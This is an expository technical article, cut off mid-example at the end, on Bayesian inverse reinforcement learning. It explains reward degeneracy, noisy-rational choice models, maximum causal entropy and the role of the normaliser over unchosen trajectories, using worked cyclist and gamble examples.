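# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from human demonstrations and the normaliser over unchosen trajectories

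## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent, usually a person, wants from a record of what it does. The answer is a reward function, a rule that scores the situations the agent can be in and the actions available in each. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses that include predicting taxi routes, anticipating pedestrians' movements and teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert operator's manoeuvres. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. To do this, it needs the probability of the observed behaviour under each candidate reward, which depends on what else the person could have done. Much of the method's difficulty comes from the normaliser, a sum over all those possibilities.

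### A ride home as a decision process

Most work in the field describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes a series of choices in a partly random world. Take a woman who cycles home from work and can go through a park or along a main road. The model of her ride has these parts:

- **States**, the situations she can be in: office, park, road, home.
- **Actions**, what she can do in each state. At the office she can head for the park or for the road. After that she can only ride on.
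- **Transitions**, the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A warden locks the park gate early one evening in ten, so heading for the park leads to the park with probability 0.9 and to the road with probability 0.1.
- **Reward**, a number $R(s)$ for each state $s$. Say 0 for the office, −1 for the park (some effort), −4 for the road (effort and traffic) and +10 for home, where the ride ends.
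- **Discount factor** $\gamma$, the weight on reward that comes one step later, here 0.9.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A trajectory, written $\xi$, is one ride from start to finish. The ride from office to park to home earns $0 + 0.9(-1) + 0.81(10) = 7.2$ in total.

To decide at the office, she needs to compare the Q-values of her actions. An action's Q-value in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking it there and following a given policy afterwards. Working backwards, the expected reward is $-1 + 0.9(10) = 8$ from the park and $-4 + 0.9(10) = 5$ from the road. Heading for the park therefore has a Q-value of $0.9(0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 5) = 6.93$, and heading for the road has a Q-value of $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. A policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action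 with the highest Q-value in every state, so with these rewards she should head for the park.

That was the forward problem, from reward to behaviour, which ordinary reinforcement learning methods are designed to solve. Now suppose an onlooker sees her turn towards the park every evening, knows the streets and the warden's habits, and wants to recover the rewards. This is the inverse problem. Russell posed it in general form in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), credit Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) with the first study of it in machine learning. Ng and Russell gave two algorithms for the case where the observer knows the whole policy and a third for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

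### Why behaviour does not settle the answer

Suppose for now that the cyclist never makes a mistake. Her choice then shows that heading for the park has at least as high a Q-value as heading for the road. The difference between the two Q-values is $0.81\,[R(\text{park}) - R(\text{road})]$, so her behaviour reveals only that $R(\text{park}) \geq R(\text{road})$. The reward for home drops out because both routes lead there. She would ride the same way whether she valued home at 10 or at −50.

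A reward of zero everywhere also makes her policy optimal, because every action then has a Q-value of zero and every policy is optimal. This reward fits any behaviour, so it is useless as an explanation, but the requirement of optimality doesn't rule it out. Ng and Russell used the term degeneracy for the general problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

Their exact condition shows how large the set is. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes action $a_1$ in every state, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. The vector $V$ of expected future rewards under the policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which rearranges to $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better next states, that is, if $P_{a_1} V \geq P_a V$ for every $a$ and in every state.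 Substituting for $V$ gives

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start the proof the same way, from the definition of an optimal action. With $R = 0$ the condition becomes $0 \geq 0$, which always holds. The condition is also linear in $R$, so doubling a reward that satisfies it, or adding two such rewards, gives another that satisfies it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress that the reward stays unidentified even when the observer has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

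Some of the surplus rewards are plausible. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of a four-state process in which the expert's action in state $s_1$ leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4 and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. The expert keeps returning to $s_1$, perhaps because it likes $s_1$, or perhaps because it likes $s_2$ or $s_3$ and goes through $s_1$ to get there.

### Picking one reward or keeping many

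Ng and Russell responded by adding a maximum-margin rule that selects one reward from the set. With the size of the rewards bounded, the rule maximises the margin by which the observed action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty for large rewards that is meant to leave most states at zero. Linear programming solves this efficiently. For the cyclist, with rewards confined between −10 and 10 and a small penalty, the rule gives the park +10, the road −10, and the office and home 0. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly but makes her indifferent to getting home. Nothing in her rides supports the zero for home, which comes from the penalty.

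For some purposes such an error does no harm. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of a state, such as traffic and effort, with unknown weights. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, so a learner who matches the demonstrator's expected totals achieves the same value, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this fact to guarantee that its algorithm performs close to the demonstrator, measured by the demonstrator's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

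However, many patterns of behaviour match the same feature totals. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) choose among them by taking the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated totals and has the greatest entropy, meaning that it is as spread out as the match allows. Arora and Doshi present this as a way to avoid the bias that margin rules introduce. They also describe the entropy methods as yielding a distribution over potential reward functions. This description is easy to misread, because the optimisation they set out for Ziebart's method uses a distribution over trajectories and returns a single vector of reward weights.

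Ramachandran and Amir argue that a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single reward, so the output should be a distribution over rewards. Their method does not need a complete policy or an infallible expert, and it can use outside knowledge about which rewards are plausible. It does need two further assumptions, a prior distribution over rewards and a model of how people err. Ng and Russell's margin rule also relies on a prior, though it leaves that prior unstated. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero.

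### Bayes' rule with two rewards

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising such a distribution. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the reward and $D$ for the observed demonstrations. Then

$$P(\theta \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{P(D)}.$$

The prior $P(\theta)$ is the probability of a reward $\theta$ before anyone looks at the data, and the posterior $P(\theta \mid D)$ is its probability after. The likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the demonstrations if the reward were $\theta$. The evidence $P(D)$ is the total probability of the data over all rewards, and dividing by it makes the posterior sum to one.

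Suppose the onlooker considers just two rewards for the cyclist. Under "calm" she mainly dislikes traffic, and under "hurry" she mainly wants to be quick, and the road is quicker. People are not perfectly consistent, so say that a calm rider heads for the park on 80% of evenings and a hurried one on 30%. (Real applications compute these figures from the reward, usually with a formula in which an option's probability grows exponentially with how good it is.) The onlooker starts at 50% for each. After one evening in the park, "calm" scores $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ and "hurry" scores $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The evidence is their sum, 0.55, and the posterior for "calm" is $0.40/0.55$, or about 73%. Further evenings multiply in the same way:

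| Evening | She heads for | Posterior for "calm" | Posterior for "hurry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | park | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | park | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | park | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | road | 84% | 16% |

The fourth evening lowers the probability of "calm", but would have ruled it out if the model had assumed a perfect rider. The prior also matters, most of all when there is little data. An onlooker who began at 10% for "calm" would be at 23% after the first evening and 68% after the third.

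The zero reward also fares worse than it did under the test of optimality, because a model of noisy choice treats consistent behaviour as evidence against indifference. Under the zero reward, the rider has no reason to favour either route, so the model predicts that she will choose the park half the time. The probability that she chooses it on all three evenings is then $0.5^3 = 0.125$, compared with $0.8^3 = 0.512$ under "calm".

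With two candidates, the evidence is a sum of two terms. With twenty states and ten possible reward levels for each, it has $10^{20}$ terms, and with continuous rewards it is an integral that rarely has a closed form. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution by a random walk. At each step, the walk proposes a reward next to its current one. If the proposal has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it has a lower one, the walk moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the lower to the higher, and otherwise stays put. In the long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability, so the list of visited rewards approximates the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir can leave the evidence uncomputed because it is the same for every $\theta$ and so cancels in the ratio, whereas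 a factor that depends on $\theta$ generally would not. With the scores after the first evening, the walk always moves from "hurry" to "calm" when that move is proposed, and moves from "calm" to "hurry" with probability $0.15/0.40 = 0.375$. It therefore spends $1/1.375$ of its time at "calm", which is the same 73% as before, obtained without calculating the evidence of 0.55.

### Why recover a reward at all

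An onlooker who only wants a machine to ride like the cyclist could skip the reward and use ordinary supervised learning to fit a direct mapping from states to actions, which is called behavioural cloning. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) treat the choice between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as a question of which describes the behaviour more compactly. The direct mapping often does, but a goal plus a planner may be more compact when the behaviour involves planning far ahead. In one of their examples, engineers recovered a reward over terrain features for a four-legged robot, and the robot's choice of footsteps generalised to different terrain. In another, engineers learned the trajectories for tying knots directly, because complex manipulation often needs a nonlinear reward that is hard to learn.

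The main argument for inferring the reward is that kind of transfer. Ng and Russell, whom Jordan Alexander quotes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), called the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If the city opens a canal path, a copy of the cyclist's policy has no entry for it, whereas a reward over traffic and effort can score it immediately. Arora and Doshi add that even a small change in how noisy the transitions are can make a copied policy unusable while leaving the reward intact. Some people also want the reward for its own sake. Ramachandran and Amir mention models of human and animal learning, preference elicitation in economics, and poker programs that must identify a weak opponent's goals.

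Choosing the wrong reward among those that fit the demonstrations also begins to matter when the reward is transferred to a new setting. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) points out that ambiguity is harmless as long as all the compatible rewards lead to the same outcome in the intended application. For example, a love of trees and a dislike of traffic may explain the same turn on the original route, but they give different values to a treeless canal path.

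The reward that the margin rule produced for the cyclist, with +10 for the park and 0 for home, fails more badly than that. A machine given this reward and the option of lingering in the park would never leave, because staying for good is worth $10/(1 - 0.9) = 100$ and riding home is worth 10. The reward treats the park as an end, when for the cyclist it was a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple example in which even slightly confusing the two makes the optimised behaviour poor under the true reward. The cyclist's rides provided no evidence about home's value, and using a posterior would not have changed that. But the posterior would have kept the prior's probabilities for that value, and someone inspecting it before use could have seen that the rides had never tested it.

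## Modelling a demonstration as a noisy choice among trajectories

The onlooker in the cyclist's case simply assumed that a calm rider heads for the park on 80% of evenings. To do without such guesses, a learner needs a formula that turns any candidate reward into probabilities of behaviour. The usual one treats a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories that the person could have shown. If $R(\xi, \theta)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$ under the reward parameters $\theta$, the person shows $\xi$ with probability

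$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi, \theta))}{\sum_{\xi' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta R(\xi', \theta))}.$$

The numerator scores the trajectory the person showed. The exponential keeps every score positive, even when the reward is negative, and makes the score climb steeply as the reward rises. The denominator is the normaliser, $Z(\theta)$, which adds up the scores of every trajectory $\xi'$ in the choice set $\mathcal{C}$, including the one shown, so that the probabilities sum to one. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the choices follow reward. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisy-rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose distribution over energy levels has the same form.

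A demonstrator is not given a list of trajectories to choose from, so Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call the choice set of a demonstration implicit. The demonstrator can search through options that nobody could have listed for her, but the learner never observes the set and may assume the wrong one.

Suppose the cyclist has three routes home, with total rewards of 2 for the park, 1 for the canal path and 0 for the main road. At $\beta = 1$ the scores are $e^2 = 7.39$, $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$. They add up to 11.11, and dividing each score by this sum gives the probabilities in the fourth column:

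| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| Canal | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Road | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The odds between two routes depend only on the difference between their rewards, because the normaliser cancels: $P(\xi_1)/P(\xi_2) = \exp(\beta[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)])$. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 148 at $\beta = 5$. Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so these choices carry no information about the overall level of reward.

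### What β measures

At $\beta = 0$, the person picks uniformly at random. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, only the best trajectories keep any probability, so a demonstration implies only that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as every other in the set. This is the trajectory version of the optimality test that many rewards passed in the cyclist example. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who favours worse trajectories.

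Jeon and colleagues describe $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Ramachandran and Amir, who write it as $\alpha$, describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. The second description fits practice better, because the noise may not come from the person. Suppose the cyclist takes the road whenever a friend is riding that way, and the model has no state for the friend. Her choices will look erratic under the model even though she never makes a mistake, and a lower $\beta$ will be needed to account for them.

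Choices also reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the reward. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 at $\beta = 1$ give exactly the same probabilities as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 at $\beta = 5$. A learner therefore has to set $\beta$ or bound the size of the rewards.

Once the scale of the rewards is fixed, $\beta$ controls how strongly a single choice counts as evidence. If one candidate reward assigns 2, 1 and 0 to the three routes and another assigns 0, 1 and 2, then seeing the rider take the road one evening favours the second by a factor of $\exp(2\beta)$. This factor is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 5$. If $\beta$ is set too high, a single mistaken choice of the road is treated as almost conclusive evidence that the rider likes the park least.

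### Why an exponential

Many formulas besides the exponential make better options more likely. For example, a learner could assign the best route a probability of 90% and split the remaining 10% equally among the others. The arguments for the exponential rest on assumptions quite different from one another.

One derivation of the model starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), which Jeon and colleagues cite for it. The axiom implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. If the cyclist picks the park 2.7 times as often as the canal path, she does so whether or not the road is open. It follows that every option has a positive weight $w$, and that she picks option $i$ with probability $w_i / \sum_j w_j$. (Each option's weight can be its odds against one fixed reference option.)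 The axiom does not specify how the weights relate to reward. If we also assume that the odds depend only on the difference in reward, $d$, we can write them as $g(d)$. The odds of park against road are the odds of park against canal times the odds of canal against road, so $g(2) = g(1)\,g(1)$, and in general $g(a + b) = g(a)\,g(b)$. The only continuous positive functions with this property are exponentials, $g(d) = \exp(\beta d)$.

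The axiom is hard to accept when some options are near-copies. Suppose the council splits the park path into two parallel lanes, each worth 2. The park's combined share at $\beta = 1$ rises from 0.67 to 0.80, though nothing the rider cares about has changed.

Economists often start instead from a person who always takes the option that looks best to her but misjudges how good each one is. In this random utility model, the cyclist perceives route $i$ as worth $U_i = \beta R_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon \leq x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. She takes route $i$ if $U_i$ is some value $u$ and every other route looks worse than $u$. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others, and writing $Z$ for $\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}$, gives

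$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{\beta R_i}\, e^{-u} \exp(-Z e^{-u})\, du = e^{\beta R_i} \int_0^{\infty} e^{-Zt}\, dt = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{Z},$$

where the middle step substitutes $t = e^{-u}$. The result is the noisy-rational formula exactly. It also gives $\beta$ a concrete meaning: measured in units of reward, the errors have a standard deviation of $1.28/\beta$, so a rider with $\beta = 5$ typically misjudges a route by about a quarter of a unit. The weak point is the independence of the errors. Two routes that share most of their length should share most of the misjudgement too.

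The remaining arguments use entropy. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated feature totals. With $f_\xi$ for the totals of trajectory $\xi$ and $\tilde{f}$ for the demonstrated average, the task is to maximise $-\sum_\xi P(\xi) \log P(\xi)$ subject to $\sum_\xi P(\xi) f_\xi = \tilde{f}$ and $\sum_\xi P(\xi) = 1$. With a multiplier $\theta$ for the feature constraint and $\lambda$ for the sum, the derivative with respect to each $P(\xi)$ must vanish:

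$$-\log P(\xi) - 1 + \theta \cdot f_\xi + \lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot f_\xi)}{Z(\theta)}.$$

This argument derives the reward, $\theta \cdot f_\xi$, whose weights are the multipliers that enforce the match. There is no separate $\beta$ because the size of the weights already sets how strongly the person favours higher-reward trajectories. But the modeller has to assume that the chosen features cover everything the person cares about.

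Jeon and colleagues assume a reward from the start and constrain only how well the person does. They build on Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. In their version, the person's average reward falls short of the best available by $\epsilon$. The noisy-rational distribution has the greatest entropy of all distributions with that shortfall, and each $\epsilon$ corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. On the three routes, a rider who averages 0.42 below the best has $\beta = 1$, and one who averages 0.007 below it has $\beta = 5$. Random choice produces a shortfall of 1, which corresponds to $\beta = 0$.

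From this they conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer accepts any option that meets a threshold. A rider who accepts any route worth at least 1, and picks evenly between the park and the canal, never takes the road. Her average shortfall is 0.5, but under the noisy-rational distribution with the same average shortfall, she would take the road 12% of the time. The derivation does show that someone who knows a person's average shortfall, and nothing else about her errors, has a principled reason to use the formula.

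The same goes for entropy arguments in general. Maximum entropy is a rule for modellers who want to assume as little as possible, whereas Luce's axiom and Gumbel noise are claims about people that experiments can refute. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) presents the formal defence of the rule as a game in which an adversary picks the true distribution from all those that fit the constraints. The maximum entropy distribution minimises the predictor's worst-case expected log loss in this game. This is a good reason to predict with it, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow an exponential, and in several respects they don't.

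### Choosing a whole route or one turn at a time

Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential to single actions. In state $s$, the person takes action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\alpha Q^*(s, a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha Q^*(s, a'))},$$

where $Q^*(s, a)$ is the Q-value of the action if the person acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over the actions available in that state, often a handful, instead of over all trajectories. For the cyclist at her office, the two Q-values were 6.93 for heading to the park and 4.5 for heading to the road, so at $\alpha = 1$ she heads for the park with probability $e^{6.93}/(e^{6.93} + e^{4.5}) = 0.92$. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, which lets them multiply such probabilities over all the observed pairs of state and action.

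The two models can assign different probabilities to the same behaviour. Suppose the road is one route and the park offers two, north or south of a pond, and all three have the same reward. The trajectory-level model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the rider first chooses between road and park, which are equally good, and then between north and south, so the road gets 50% and each park route 25%. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar example and notes that the action-level probabilities can change for the return trip, where the forks come in a different order. The paper compares this to label bias, a known problem in models that label sequences such as sentences, because a path competes for probability only with the alternatives at each fork, not directly with paths that branched off earlier.

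As a result, the action-level model may not give the best route the highest probability. If both park routes have a reward of 2 and the road has 1.5, the model compares 2 with 1.5 at the first fork, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gives the park 0.62 and the road 0.38. The park's share then splits into 0.31 for each route, so the road becomes the most likely route although it has the lowest reward. The trajectory-level model gives each park route 0.38 and the road 0.23, which matches the order of their rewards. Label bias is not always a fault, though. If the rider hardly notices which side of the pond she is on, the park is effectively one option, and giving the road 50% and each park route 25% describes her indifference between park and road better than giving each route a third.

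The paper also tested both models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The researchers trained on a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the remaining 7,403. The most probable route under the trajectory-level model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-level model, a small difference that the researchers report as statistically significant. The average log probability of a trip was −6.85 under the trajectory-level model and −7.91 under the action-level model, so the trajectory-level model typically gave a real trip almost three times as much probability. This gap may be partly due to the choice set, because the researchers trained the trajectory-level model on a limited class of reasonably good routes, which leaves fewer alternatives to share the probability.

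Under certain conditions the disagreement disappears. If the person makes only one real choice and everything after it follows automatically, an action's Q-value is just the reward of the one trajectory it leads to, and the formulas coincide. With several forks, they coincide if $Q^*$ gives way to a softened Q-value. Setting $\beta = 1$ and ignoring the discount,

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s, a) = R(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[V^{\text{soft}}(s')], \qquad V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q^{\text{soft}}(s, a),$$

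where $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next state $s'$. The person takes action $a$ with probability $\exp(Q^{\text{soft}}(s, a) - V^{\text{soft}}(s))$. An ordinary Q-value takes the maximum over later actions. The logarithm of a sum is a soft maximum, which also rises with the number of good continuations.

At the pond, the soft value is $\log(e^2 + e^2) = 2.69$, compared with 1.5 for the road. The park now gets 0.77 at the first fork, and half of that is 0.38 for each park route, as in the trajectory-level model. Gleave and Toyer prove that this always works when transitions are deterministic and the starting state is known. Along a trajectory, each action contributes a factor $\exp(R + V^{\text{soft}}(s') - V^{\text{soft}}(s))$. In the product, the value of each state cancels against the same value in the next factor, so only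 the total reward and the value of the starting state $s_0$ survive:

$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\exp(V^{\text{soft}}(s_0))}.$$

The denominator is the normaliser over all trajectories. If the discount factor is below 1, the terms no longer cancel, and the product of action probabilities does not have this simple form.

Ramachandran and Amir's own version, which uses $Q^*$, comes close to the trajectory-level model when the rationality parameter is large and there is a single best trajectory, since both then put nearly all the probability on it. When several trajectories tie for best, the two models can still differ, however rational the rider is. The trajectory-level model gives each of the three equally good routes a probability of one third, while the $Q^*$ version gives them 50%, 25% and 25%.

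### Actions with uncertain outcomes

So far, the rider has always got the route they chose. If a warden sometimes locks the gate, the rider chooses only an action, and the trajectory also depends on chance. The simple trajectory-level model goes badly wrong here, as a small example shows. One action gives a reward of +10 or −10 with equal probability, and another always gives 0. Both have the same average reward, so a person who cares only about average reward has no reason to prefer either.

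For uncertain transitions, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* multiplies each trajectory's exponential by the probability of the chance events in it. There are three trajectories, with these weights at $\beta = 1$:

- gamble and win: $0.5 \times e^{10} = 11{,}013$
- gamble and lose: $0.5 \times e^{-10} = 0.00002$
- take the sure 0: $e^0 = 1$

The gamble's probability is therefore $11{,}013/11{,}014 = 0.9999$. The model assigns almost all of that probability to the winning trajectory, which a real person could produce at most half the time. Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the chance factor inside the exponential, where it becomes a penalty of $\log 2 = 0.69$. The modelled person behaves as if she could guarantee the winning outcome by giving up 0.69 units of reward, so the gamble is worth about 9.31 to her.

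The paper offered this formula as an approximation. It holds if chance has a limited effect on behaviour and the normaliser is about the same however the chance events turn out. In the gamble, the normaliser is $e^{10} + 1 = 22{,}027$ if the coin lands well and 1.00005 if it lands badly. The exact formula that it approximates computes the choice probabilities for each way the coin could land, then averages them. That gives $(0.99995 + 0.00005)/2 = 0.5$, which looks right only because the gamble is symmetric. The exact formula models a person who already knows how the coin will land, so she gambles when she will win and declines when she will lose.

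*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixes this by maximising a different entropy. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty in each action given only what the person knows when she takes it, since future states can't influence earlier actions. The entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the coin, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Even with the coin kept fair, a modeller who maximised it would give the gamble a probability of 2/3, because gambling leads to two trajectories and declining leads to one.

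The solution to the causal problem is the softened Q-value given above, with its average over next states left in. That average comes before the exponential. The gamble's Q-value is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$, the sure option's is also 0, and the probability of gambling is $e^0/(e^0 + e^0) = 0.5$. Raising the possible loss to 30 separates this from the lucky 0.5 of the person who foresees the coin:

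| How the model treats chance | Gamble of +10 or −10 | Gamble of +10 or −30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trajectories by chance × exp(reward) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Assumes the person knows the outcome in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Maximises causal entropy | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

Only the causal model's predictions change when the loss is larger. It still assumes that the person judges a gamble by its average reward, but someone who dislikes risk would decline the first gamble more than half the time.

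A learner that uses the simple model to infer rewards from behaviour would make the same error. Suppose someone with these rewards turns the first gamble down. The simple model gives this choice a probability of about 1 in 11,000, so the learner would conclude that winning is worth far less to her than 10. The causal model gives it a probability of one half, so it is unsurprising. Gleave and Toyer describe a case with higher stakes, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long, safe path, or try a shortcut that half the time ends in a state worth −100. If the agent discounts the future heavily enough, the simple model predicts the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return.

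Ziebart and colleagues tested the causal model on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances. They made five flawed demonstrations of hovering by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions, learned a cost function from them, and built a new controller that was optimal for the learned cost. The new controller did at least as well as the demonstrations under the original cost function, which the theory guarantees for quadratic costs like theirs. A controller from a maximum-margin method did poorly because no cost function made the flawed flights optimal. The researchers generated the flaws at random, so the result supports the method's handling of noisy demonstrations and random disturbances but doesn't test whether human pilots err in the same way.

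## What the normaliser over unchosen trajectories contributes

The numerator of the noisy-rational formula measures how good a demonstration is under a candidate reward $\theta$, and the normaliser $Z(\theta)$ measures how good the whole choice set is under the same reward. A learner needs both, because a demonstration's high score is little evidence for $\theta$ if a far better trajectory was available.

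Suppose the cyclist rides through the park, and the onlooker compares two candidate rewards at $\beta = 1$. The "green" reward assigns 2 to the park, 1 to the canal path and 0 to the road, as before. The "fast" reward assigns them 5, 6 and 8.

| Reward | Park | Canal | Road | Score of the park ride | $Z(\theta)$ | Probability of the park ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 0.67 |
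| Fast | 5 | 6 | 8 | 148.4 | 3,532.8 | 0.04 |

On the numerators alone, the ride favours "fast" by a factor of 20. But a rider with the "fast" reward could have got 8 by taking the road, which makes $Z$ large for that reward. After division by $Z$, the ride favours "green" by a factor of 16.

The likelihood is therefore mostly a measure of how far the demonstration falls short of the best alternative. With $n$ trajectories in the choice set, $Z$ is at least as large as its largest term and at most $n$ times as large, so

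$$\beta\,[R(\xi, \theta) - \max_{\xi'} R(\xi', \theta)] - \log n \;\leq\; \log P(\xi \mid \theta) \;\leq\; \beta\,[R(\xi, \theta) - \max_{\xi'} R(\xi', \theta)].$$

Under the "fast" reward, the park ride scores 3 less than the best route, and its log probability is −3.2. The additional 0.2 drop comes from the normaliser's terms for the canal path, which also scores higher than the park ride, and for the park ride itself.

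### Matching the demonstrated features

The role of $Z$ is easiest to see in how a learner adjusts $\theta$. Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(\xi, \theta) = \theta \cdot f_\xi$, where $f_\xi$ lists the feature totals of trajectory $\xi$. The log-likelihood of one demonstration is

$$\log P(\xi \mid \theta) = \beta\,\theta \cdot f_\xi - \log Z(\theta).$$

Its gradient with respect to $\theta$ gives the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest. The first term contributes $\beta f_\xi$. For the second, the chain rule gives

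$$\nabla \log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \sum_{\xi'} \beta f_{\xi'} \exp(\beta\,\theta \cdot f_{\xi'}) = \beta \sum_{\xi'} P(\xi' \mid \theta)\, f_{\xi'} = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[f].$$

Dividing each score by $Z$ turns it back into a probability, so the sum is the average of the features that the model expects the person to produce. Subtracting gives

$$\nabla \log P(\xi \mid \theta) = \beta\,(f_\xi - \mathbb{E}_\theta[f]),$$

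or $\beta$ times the difference between the observed and the expected features. With several independent demonstrations, the gradients add up.

Say the only feature is kilometres on car-free paths, with 2 for the park, 1 for the canal and 0 for the road. Over ten evenings the cyclist takes the park five times, the canal three times and the road twice, an average of 1.3 km. The table gives the gradient per ride at $\beta = 1$:

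| $\theta$ | Expected km | Gradient with $Z$ | Gradient without $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.30 | +1.3 |
| 0.47 | 1.30 | 0 | +1.3 |
| 1 | 1.58 | −0.28 | +1.3 |

At $\theta = 0$ the model's expected number of car-free kilometres is lower than the number she rides, so the learner raises the weight. At $\theta = 1$ it is higher, so the learner lowers the weight. The expected and observed numbers match at $\theta = 0.47$, where the model gives the three routes probabilities of 49%, 31% and 19%, close to the observed shares. Without $Z$ the gradient is always +1.3. The learner would raise the weight indefinitely just because she rides some car-free kilometres, even though she sometimes takes the road.

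*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits its weights with this gradient. Its model of taxi drivers described each trip by 22 totals, including miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. If the model's trips contained more hard left turns than the drivers' own, the next update would lower the reward for those turns. When transitions are deterministic, the second derivative of the log-likelihood is $-\beta^2$ times the variance of the features under the model. This is never positive, so the log-likelihood is concave and the search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

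That variance also determines how much we can learn about the weight from a demonstration. At $\theta = 0.47$ the variance of car-free kilometres is 0.60, so for ten rides the curvature is 6.0. With a flat prior, the posterior is then roughly a bell curve centred on 0.47 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{6.0} = 0.41$. If all three routes had the same number of car-free kilometres, the variance would be zero and we could learn nothing about the weight from any number of rides.

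The balance point doesn't always exist. If the cyclist took the park route every evening, her average would be 2 km, which the model's expectation approaches but never reaches. The gradient would stay positive at every finite $\theta$, and the likelihood would keep rising towards 1. A learner who maximises the likelihood would push the weight towards infinity, while a Bayesian learner would rely on the prior to rule out extreme values.

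### Learning how to hold a cup

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give an example in which dropping $Z$ reverses the conclusion. A robot arm is learning how to carry a cup. A demonstration is a single angle $s$, anywhere from 0 (horizontal) to $\pi/2$ (vertical), and the reward is

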